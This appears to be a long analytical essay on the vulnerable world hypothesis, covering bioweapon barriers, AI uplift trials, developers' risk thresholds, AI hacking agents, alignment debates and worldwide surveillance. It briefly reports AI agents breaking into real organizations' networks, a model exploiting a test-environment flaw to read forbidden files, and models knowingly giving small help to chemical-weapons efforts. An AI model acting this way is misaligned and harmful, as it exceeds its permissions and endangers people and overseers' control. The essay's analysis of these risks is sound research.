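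People who hold the higher estimates reply that past plagues are a poor guide, because natural selection doesn't favour diseases for killing as many people as possible, whereas a designer could aim for that. An attacker could also release more than one disease, or release one in many places. These are reasons why history may understate the danger, but no estimate of its size follows from them. The same people often say that the best evidence is too dangerous to publish. That may well be true, since a convincing demonstration could double as instructions, but it means outsiders must rely mostly on trust.

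Another reply, which matters more for the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that the hypothesis requires the death of only 15 per cent of humanity, not extinction. Thorstad's points about remote islands and people in hiding are strong reasons to doubt that a disease would kill everyone, but they have little bearing on whether it could kill one person in seven. His points about motive and difficulty also apply to the smaller catastrophe, but less strongly, because more people might want to cause it and fewer things would have to go right. Someone could therefore agree with nearly everything Thorstad says about extinction and still think a biological Type-1 vulnerability is a real possibility.

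### One large barrier or several smaller ones

The difference between the two histories also affects how each kind of protection might fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group must succeed separately at each of the five parts of making and using a weapon. For a nuclear weapon, let the chance of success be 1 per cent for materials and 90 per cent for each of the other four parts. The chance of succeeding at all five is then about 0.7 per cent. Making the other four parts certain would raise it only to 1 per cent, while raising the chance for materials to 90 per cent would raise it to 59 per cent.

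For a biological weapon, suppose the chance of success is 30 per cent for each of the five parts. The overall chance is then about 0.2 per cent. Making any one part certain raises it only to 0.8 per cent, so no single invention makes much difference. But if the chance for all five rises to 90 per cent, the overall chance is again 59 per cent.

Real obstacles aren't independent, and a group that learns from its mistakes, as Aum did with chemical weapons, improves its chances with each attempt. The comparison still shows why the two barriers need different kinds of attention. The nuclear barrier depends mostly on fissile material, which governments can count and guard. That makes it unusually easy to maintain, but a cheap and inconspicuous way to produce the material would remove most of the protection at once. The obstacles to biological weapons lie in skill, organization and delivery, where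 there is much less to inspect. A single breakthrough is unlikely to remove them all, but generally better tools and services could weaken several together, and there might be no obvious moment when the danger arrived.

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because of the properties of uranium and plutonium. Biological weapons have been hard because living things are difficult to work with and secretive groups learn badly. Neither barrier came from a general law that powerful weapons must be hard to make. A future technology might have its own barrier that nobody has thought of yet, but it might also use common materials and need no more skill than a kit requires. In that case, the barriers that have protected people from these two weapons would not apply.

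## Whether AI lowers the cost of causing catastrophe

Aum Shinrikyo had money and time, but its leaders lacked the practical skill to grow bacteria, and any expert they recruited might have gone to the police. AI could make up for a shortage of skilled, trusted people by teaching a novice to do harmful work that experts already understand, by doing the work itself, or by helping experts discover something worse. Researchers have tested AI's ability to teach novices in a laboratory, and AI systems acting on their own have broken into real computer networks. The claim that AI could help experts make more dangerous discoveries still rests mostly on argument.

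### Teaching a novice known work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do well on written questions about laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about why experiments go wrong, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent in 2025. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Written procedures tend to leave out troubleshooting, so this result seems to weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. But answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment, and a novice may not know what to ask.

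*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that measured uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the means they already had. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without any AI, and the other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

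The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Staff told the participants what result to aim for but not how to get it, didn't explain the equipment, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person means very little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters and with AI more than doubling them.

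The trial was this uninformative because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The partial results look better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The interval for this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and under the model, the probability that the effect is positive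 is about 86 per cent.

Small gains at each stage could compound into a large one over a whole project. If AI independently multiplied the chance of success at each of three tasks by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7-fold. The researchers estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for the three central tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so a gain that large is unlikely for the models they tested.

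But later models could do more than these figures suggest. The models dated from mid-2025 and often produced wrong DNA sequences, an error that newer and more specialized systems make less often. The participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 per cent of those who had it never showed a model a picture of their work. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt would be, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to acquire anything, could do the tasks separately and had nothing to hide.

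More than half of the novices in the group without AI learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, although the researchers had expected the task to depend on skills that people normally learn from a mentor. The tacit-knowledge barrier may therefore be lower for some techniques than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel suggest, with or without AI. It was much higher for assembling DNA and making the virus.

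In the attack-rate model, if 1.4 times as many people can carry out an attack and motives stay the same, there will be 1.4 times as many attacks. That would be a real increase in danger, but far smaller than the ten-thousandfold rise in the earlier example, where a tool also broke the link between ability and peaceful motives.

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when the specialists assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chance would rise from about 3 per cent to about 14 per cent. Bostrom's threshold is about 12,000 times as high as the survey's 100,000 deaths.

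Most of the specialists had not expected AI to do so well on the test until after 2030, but it seems to have done so before the survey was published. The specialists and superforecasters who predicted the result of the laboratory trial expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 per cent. So experts seem to have underestimated how quickly the models would improve on written tests and overestimated how much this would help a beginner in the laboratory.

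More than a hundred experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report notes that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a good reason for precautions, but it is much weaker evidence than finding that the models provide it.

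### What the developers' thresholds mean

AI companies publish thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

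In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters that block dangerous requests, while only vetted users get Mythos, which has fewer filters.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and deployed it with the same protections. The company first took this kind of precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, explaining that better test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education.

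OpenAI's levels are roughly parallel. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It counts as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and described this as a precaution. It has separate levels for cybersecurity, where Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level.

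A CB-1 rating is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues. "Meaningfully help" isn't defined numerically, so a tool that makes each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed might qualify. The newer models are also much stronger. It is sensible for a careful company to apply the lower threshold before it has proof, but this makes the rating a poor measure of how many people could complete a weapon.

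The companies mostly evaluate their own models. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, though it also engages outside testers. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research, and did not think the company's report adequately supported this conclusion. That review concerned a different threshold from CB-1 and CB-2, and METR later tested Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the model's research abilities. Still, the review shows that a developer can draw a confident conclusion from a weak argument.

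A developer has more reason to resist concluding that a model has crossed the higher threshold, since that could mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give significant uplift to people who pose a threat without meeting the new wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

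The new wording is more specific, which makes it easier to test. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that it covers only whether AI can substitute for experts and ignores other ways AI might help to produce a new weapon. This criticism is fair, because a model that let an existing team of experts work three times as fast could help them produce a new weapon much sooner without replacing any of them.

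### Agents that do the work themselves

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks by running programs, using websites and reacting to the results. Their abilities are easiest to measure in computer security, because an attack takes place entirely on computers and testers can simulate the target.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. On one range, an agent must complete 32 steps to get from a first look at a company's network to full control of it. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. No defenders were watching the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, but weaker evidence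 about a well-defended one.

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents in security tests had broken into the computers of real organizations that nobody had meant them to attack. Anthropic says it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of such disclosures. It also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

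These break-ins are closer to Bostrom's Type-0 accidents than to his Type-1 misuse, because no malicious person was behind them. But an agent that can break into a company by mistake can presumably also do it for someone who asks and can get past its safeguards.

Even if AI makes it cheap to break into computers, causing a catastrophe that way would still be far from cheap. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the most destructive so far, did an estimated $10 billion of damage to companies around the world. World GDP is now about $110 trillion a year, so halving it, as the economic part of Bostrom's threshold requires, would take losses equal to 5,500 NotPetyas every year for over a decade. During that time, victims could restore data from backups, disconnect machines and repair the flaws that let attackers in, and AI can help them find such flaws before attackers do.

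The exceptions are attacks that cause lasting physical harm. An attacker who damaged electricity grid equipment in many countries at once might leave hospitals and water supplies without power for months. An intruder might also cause a false alarm in a system that controls nuclear weapons, or steal dangerous research that makes another weapon easier to build. In each case the intrusion is easy only if the target is badly protected, and most of the harm would come through something else, such as a fragile grid or a nuclear arsenal. Easy hacking therefore makes existing dangers worse, but there is little evidence that it is a Type-1 vulnerability on its own.

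AI agents may matter more because they could replace human accomplices, who might talk. They could do the planning, calculations and purchasing for a group like Aum. For a biological weapon, a person or machine would still have to do the physical work, and an agent that ordered that work from outside laboratories would face the same checks as any other customer.

### Discovering new methods faster

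Bostrom's black ball is more likely to be something new, and AI could lead to such a discovery much sooner, even if nobody was looking for it. If AI helped only with known work, the worst outcome would be that more people could use weapons that experts already understand.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI does as much research as people do, it will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by humans.

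They calculate that a thousandfold increase in research effort over ten years would be more than enough for a century of progress. They raise the requirement to ten thousandfold to allow for the limits that equipment and experiments impose. Even their cautious projection is a ten-billion-fold increase in the decade after AI catches up with humans, which seems far more than enough.

Most of this margin disappears if additional thinking soon stops being useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a note that researchers might run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. In a simple model of this, multiplying research effort by ten million makes progress only about 13 times as fast, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear", but answer that AI could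 reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest extremely well. This should help a good deal in fields such as computational biology, but less in drug development, where researchers eventually have to test a substance in a living body.

The same limit applies to weapons. A designer of a new disease could not be sure how it would spread among people without releasing it. The designers of the bomb tested in Castle Bravo underestimated its yield by a factor of two and a half, with far better tools than most attackers would have. This uncertainty offers some protection against attackers who need a precise weapon, but less against accidents or attackers who don't mind being wrong.

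Faster progress would also leave less warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the developments of the last century squeezed into a decade. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Szilard's almost twelve years of warning would shrink to about fourteen months. Governments, elections and treaty negotiations would not speed up as much, so a just-in-time response like the one that worked for CFCs would have much less time to work.

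The destructive technologies they expect from such a period include engineered diseases, swarms of tiny armed drones, far larger nuclear arsenals and machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. They estimate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. The calculation is correct (10 billion drones of 16 cubic centimetres each take up 160,000 cubic metres), but it covers only storage space. Somebody would still have to build that many working drones and get them to their targets.

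Drone armies and nuclear stockpiles need a large industrial base, so they would mainly be dangerous in the hands of states or very rich companies, which makes them a Type-2a danger. Of the technologies on the list, only engineered diseases and self-copying machines might be usable cheaply by a few people, because a small release could multiply on its own. Of these two, only the diseases seem close to existing science.

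### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, is the power it confers, whether people or machines end up using it. He therefore disagrees with the many people worried about advanced AI who see alignment as the main task. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend and to refuse what they should not do. Those who emphasize it usually fear that a superintelligence would otherwise escape human control.

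He starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature is always dual-use, so people can use it for good or ill. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics and much of molecular biology possible, but it also helped make nuclear weapons possible. An AI that understood biology well enough to design excellent therapies would understand most of what it takes to design a plague. If recipes for ruin exist, a system that speeds up science will tend to uncover them sooner, including some that people might never have found by themselves.

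Nielsen accepts that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests has had some success with today's chatbots, but he thinks the situation is unstable. He expects armies, and people who regard limits as censorship, to want systems without them. Developers can reuse the techniques behind a safe model to build an unsafe one, and others can cheaply remove the safeguards from a published model. He also thinks safety is a less stable goal for an AI system than truth, because the line between safe and dangerous knowledge depends on a shifting social consensus, while reality is a fixed target.

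Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches safe. Societies prevent fires by making everything around the match safer rather than by putting guardrails on matches, and the United States alone was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014. Nielsen thinks making the world outside the AI safe in this way matters most, and that it has always been slower, more expensive and less profitable than making the product itself safe.

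He goes further and says that much alignment work does harm. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite and useful enough to become a huge commercial success, which set off a race to build stronger systems. He argues that companies pay for alignment because customers want well-behaved products, and that each success brings dangerous capabilities closer while nobody has a similar incentive to prepare society for them.

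The conclusion that alignment is not sufficient seems right. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be dangerous if its owner wanted to kill people, and one that refused its owner would not prevent somebody else from building another. The claim that alignment work makes matters worse is harder to establish, because it depends on how much slower AI would have advanced without that work and on what would have happened instead. Companies might have sold less reliable systems, for example. Nielsen's story about ChatGPT is plausible, but he does not estimate either effect, and he says he hopes he is "totally wrong".

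Safeguards can also be useful without holding everywhere, contrary to what his instability argument assumes. If the best systems refuse dangerous requests and the unguarded ones are a year or two behind, most would-be attackers get only weaker help during that time, and defenders can prepare. The refusals have to work, though, and so far they have been imperfect. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company's finding that, in certain tests of computer use, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help to chemical weapons efforts. The delay also helps little if the first dangerous discovery needs only one success, or if nobody uses the extra time.

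A more ambitious hope is that an aligned superintelligence would notice dangerous lines of research early, steer away from them and invent defences before anyone else invents the threats. People foresaw the nuclear chain reaction years before the bomb was built, and a superintelligence might have better foresight. Nielsen agrees that AI will have to help with defence, but he doubts that defence will keep pace automatically. One person can create a threat, while defending against it usually takes a coordinated effort by a whole society, which can act only as fast as its institutions allow.

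MacAskill and Moorhouse make this objection more precise by asking which problems people can safely leave to an aligned superintelligence. They think it makes sense to leave some, such as governing nanotechnology that will probably arrive late. But they list highly destructive technologies among the threats that could appear before any AI is good enough to deal with them. Some preparations also take years however good the advice is, since governments have to negotiate treaties and people have to learn new jobs. An AI could quickly design an excellent mask, but people would still have to make and distribute billions of them.

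Nielsen takes seriously the reply that institutions have coped before. In a postscript he imagines asking someone in 5000 BCE about a future in which individuals had a thousand times as much destructive power. Widespread ruin would have seemed the only possible outcome, yet people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He thinks it would be foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough again. He also expects the people who worry to keep looking wrong in the short term, because AI will bring large benefits and society will solve the early problems as they come. If he is right, a few good years with advanced AI would be weak evidence about whether it was leading to a recipe for ruin, but his argument would also be difficult to test during those years.

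Nielsen's argument is weakest on loss of control. He calls it a special case of the broader danger, with superintelligence itself as "a kind of recipe for ruin". That stretches his own term, because a recipe for ruin is supposed to be simple and cheap, while the leading AI systems need enormous data centres and some of the most expensive engineering in the world. An AI that turned against people could also do great harm with ordinary technology if it already ran factories, power stations and armed robots. This could happen even in a world with no recipes for ruin, where alignment would be the main protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover and the spread of destructive technologies as separate challenges, and a government that had dealt with one would still have to deal with the other.

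## Surveillance and worldwide enforcement

If somebody discovered a cheap method of mass killing and the ingredients were already on sale everywhere, governments would have few ways to respond. Bostrom considers five: trying to keep the method secret, restrict the ingredients, deter attackers with the threat of punishment, take more care over risky research, or catch people before they act.

Bostrom finds that only intercepting attackers before they act could work in general. Secrecy and control of ingredients both fail in his "easy nukes" scenario. Threats don't stop someone who is willing to die, and more careful research doesn't stop an attacker who already has the method. Interception works even if the weapon needs no rare ingredient and the attacker doesn't fear punishment. A general defence against Type-1 vulnerabilities therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing.

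How well interception works depends on how long the preparations take, whether anyone can observe them, and whether they look different from ordinary behaviour. The police have many chances to catch five people who work on a weapon for a year, but almost none to catch one person who needs a minute with a battery. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 cases, but he doesn't estimate how many.

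### Why enforcement would have to be worldwide

If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a country with 1 per cent of the world's population contains about 80 such people. If that country had no policing and a single release of a disease could kill billions, perfect policing everywhere else would protect nobody, because the attack could come from there. Bostrom concludes that it would be "unacceptable" for even a single state to lack the necessary controls. He compares a state that refused them, even to honour a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

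Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance is conditional, though it is often read as a proposal to put everyone under surveillance now. It applies to a technology that can kill billions in a single use, and he allows for any other mechanism that would prevent misuse almost perfectly. If a weapon destroyed one city at a time, a few unpoliced countries would endanger some cities but might not bring down civilization. If the danger came from rival governments, watching citizens might make it worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

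Bostrom's argument supports an enforcer that can settle the few disputes on which civilization depends. It could leave schools, taxes and most laws to individual countries, so it would not have to be a world government in the usual sense. The enforcer could be a treaty organization, or a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. Bostrom acknowledges that his hypothesis gives no reason to insist that it be fully legitimate, so more institutions could fill the role, including some that would be harder to accept.

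### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government could use such a system.

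Bostrom writes that if the surveillance system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Covering today's 8.2 billion people would cost $1.15 trillion, or just over 1 per cent of a world GDP of about $110 trillion. In 2019, when his paper appeared, the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. His claim holds comfortably only if GDP is adjusted for the lower prices in poor countries. His estimate is still the right order of magnitude, and the total is less than half of what the world spends on its armed forces.

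The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate. It comes to 38 cents a day, or 1.6 cents for each hour of monitoring, and has to cover the device, the data connection, storage, analysis and staff. If officers were watching one person in a thousand at any given moment, about 8 million would have to be on duty, or 34 million in total if each worked a 40-hour week. At $10,000 a year each, their wages alone would take about 30 per cent of the budget. The burden would also be very uneven. In a country that produces $500 per person a year, $140 is more than a quarter of output, so rich countries would have to pay for much of a worldwide system.

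Bostrom thinks the Panopticon might still save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce the need for courts and prisons. The savings depend on the system working as described, which is hardest when the crime is extremely rare.

### False alarms

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting an attack, and that surveillance software flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

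The ratio is this bad because innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one. Detecting every plotter would hardly improve it. To get down to 100 innocent people per plotter, the software would have to flag only a tenth as many innocent people, or one in 10,000.

Bostrom expects that if attackers had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. One extreme measure he mentions is imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. He is predicting how frightened voters would react, not recommending the policy, and he suggests milder versions, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous equipment or requiring only people on a watch list to wear surveillance tags.

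In the Panopticon, a flag first triggers another check. The table shows the results if each further check is as accurate as the initial one and its errors are independent of the others.

| Number of checks | Innocent people still flagged | Plotters still flagged | Plotters missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 million | 7,920 | 80 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 7,841 | 159 |
| 3 | 8 | 7,762 | 238 |

Three checks would almost eliminate the false alarms if their errors were independent, but real checks tend to make the same mistakes. A chemistry teacher who keeps odd equipment at home may look suspicious to an officer for the same reason the software flagged him. If the second check clears only 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged, 800,000 remain under suspicion, and false alarms still outnumber real threats by about a hundred to one.

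Extra checks also let more plotters through. If each of the 238 who escape kills 150,000 people, about 36 million die. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but only 3 per cent of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The argument for surveillance is strongest for weapons that can kill over a billion people in one attack, but surveillance is also least reliable against them, because a single miss is enough to reach the threshold. To keep the chance of missing anyone below 1 per cent, the system would have to stop each of the 8,000 plotters with a probability of about 99.9999 per cent.

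If the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people every day, an average person will hear from a freedom officer every two or three years. At ten minutes per case, about 170,000 officers could handle the resulting 8 million false alarms a day. Bostrom also suggests showing each anonymous clip to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them want an investigation. At that rate of alarms, one person in ten would have to watch a clip on any given day.

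Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it improves the ratio of false alarms to plotters caught only if plotters are more common in the watched group than in the general population. If the authorities monitor a million people with laboratory training, and one in a million of them is a plotter, they should expect one plotter and a thousand false alarms. If a list of 8 million people contained all 8,000 plotters, one check would flag about 8,000 innocent people and 7,920 plotters. But whoever drew up that list would make mistakes too.

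A second check also protects innocent people only if officials are willing to clear them. According to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

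### What AI had changed by 2026

Mass surveillance used to require an enormous number of people. Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, cites an estimate that about one in thirty East Germans served as an informer. The same share of today's world population would be about 270 million. Informers were also unreliable, since they could lie, lose interest or take pity on a neighbour.

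AI can replace much of this labour. By 2026, general-purpose models could transcribe conversations in many languages, describe what was happening in a video and compare it with a person's other records. Continuous video was still expensive to analyse. In 2025, even with the cheapest commercial models, analysing an hour of low-quality footage cost roughly a few cents, or several hundred dollars per person per year. That is more than Bostrom's whole budget, but prices have been falling quickly, and a system could skip the hours when people are asleep.

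Making surveillance data cheaper to analyze does not make the analysis accurate. There are very few recordings of people preparing a catastrophic attack, so developers have little data to train or test their software on, and none for a weapon that nobody has invented. Dissent is much easier to find because people express political opinions all the time. Amodei has warned that a powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so openly. AI surveillance may therefore become useful to a dictator well before it can reliably stop a lone attacker.

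Developers and governments have already fought over this kind of use. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and said that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

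The department said it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Anthropic was concerned that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Both sides have a point. Voters can't remove the head of a software company, but a limit to lawful uses offers little protection if the law was written when nobody could analyse so much data. Anthropic's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because a government can turn to another supplier or use a model that anyone can download. The exception covered only domestic surveillance, so it would not have protected people in other countries from a worldwide system.

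### The risk of a lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that world government could be worse than the dangers it is supposed to prevent. In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, he quotes his own estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He finds it especially frightening that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating one.

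Part of Caplan's reasoning, from an earlier post, Econlib (2005), is that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who will keep it going. While freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those people see tends to weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no other countries to learn from or compete with. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he also thinks better surveillance and leaders who live much longer would help such a regime last.

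His 5 per cent is a guess, and he admits he has never lost sleep over the possibility. 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower. *Stable totalitarianism*, an online overview of the subject, also describes such an outcome as unlikely, but warns that totalitarians could capture the bodies that monitor and enforce agreements on other global risks.

Caplan's figure, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.5 per cent per century. Suppose worldwide surveillance made a lasting tyranny ten times as likely, or 5 per cent per century. Someone who considers such a tyranny as bad as the devastation of civilization should accept the surveillance only if it reduces the chance of devastation by more than 4.5 percentage points per century. Someone who considers the tyranny worse, because civilization could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, should demand a larger reduction. Nobody knows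 the right multiplier, but anyone who recommends the surveillance needs some view about it.

Governments have also killed far more people than terrorists have. *Stable totalitarianism* puts the number killed by totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century at over 100 million. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000. In less than four years, the Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population, a larger share than the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Surveillance that lets a state catch every poisoner also lets it catch every strike organizer. The state may also want dangerous weapons for itself, and Bostrom suggests that a world authority could keep a nuclear arsenal in case any country tried to break out of the system.

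Bostrom considers whether rulers might kill a large part of their own population. The risk of rebellion and economic collapse now deters them, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove that risk. He replies that the same inventions would make mass killing less useful, because the ruler would already be secure and society would be rich enough to support everyone. This is only partly reassuring, because the Khmer Rouge killed people out of ideology and suspicion, even though much of the killing damaged the country they wanted to rule.

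His more general answer is that surveillance and global governance would also have benefits. Governments could punish crime less harshly if they nearly always prevented it, and a world authority could stop wars and save much of the money that countries spend on weapons. He leaves open whether these benefits outweigh the dangers, so critics who say he recommends a police state have misread him. Anyone who wants to use his argument to justify one still has to weigh the benefits against the dangers.

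### No way out and no privacy

People under a bad government can sometimes leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere. Competition between countries also shows which policies work. Bostrom concedes that a world order with one central authority has a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest took control, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better alternative.

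He replies that the authority needs only a narrow set of powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that a specialized body can inspect dangerous facilities without governing anyone. But North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, and the authority Bostrom describes would need the power to prevent that. An organization that could force inspections on a nuclear-armed state could also force other things on it, whatever the organization's charter said.

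Königs separates three privacy worries about surveillance: that a government collects people's data, that somebody looks at it, and that somebody misuses it. He imagines a perfectly stable and benevolent democracy that records everything, never leaks data and enforces only just laws. He thinks it would be irrational to object to surveillance there, so the problem must be access and misuse rather than collection.

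Königs does not think any actual government is like this. Democracies can decay and leave their surveillance systems to worse successors. Democracies may also use surveillance to enforce laws that carry excessive punishments or have doubtful democratic support. Even a working democracy can abuse surveillance, as the United States did when the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King.

People may also change their behaviour even when nobody is watching. Bostrom worries that if everything seems to be on the record, people will become bland and cautious, and those with unusual opinions or ways of life will have nowhere to hide from an intolerant majority. Königs' hypothetical state would avoid this only if its citizens trusted it completely.

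Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that an overwhelming majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. That would leave most dissent alone, since very few opinions are opposed so widely or so strongly. But the cameras would record everything, and an update could let software that recognizes someone building a bomb also recognize someone reading a banned book. The limit would therefore depend on whoever controls the updates.

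### Surveillance held in reserve

A government could try to avoid these dangers by building the system and leaving most of it switched off. Bostrom, who calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", suggests it because it might be too late to start building once a danger appears. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but Sanchez warns that such a system would be hard to dismantle and "too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands.

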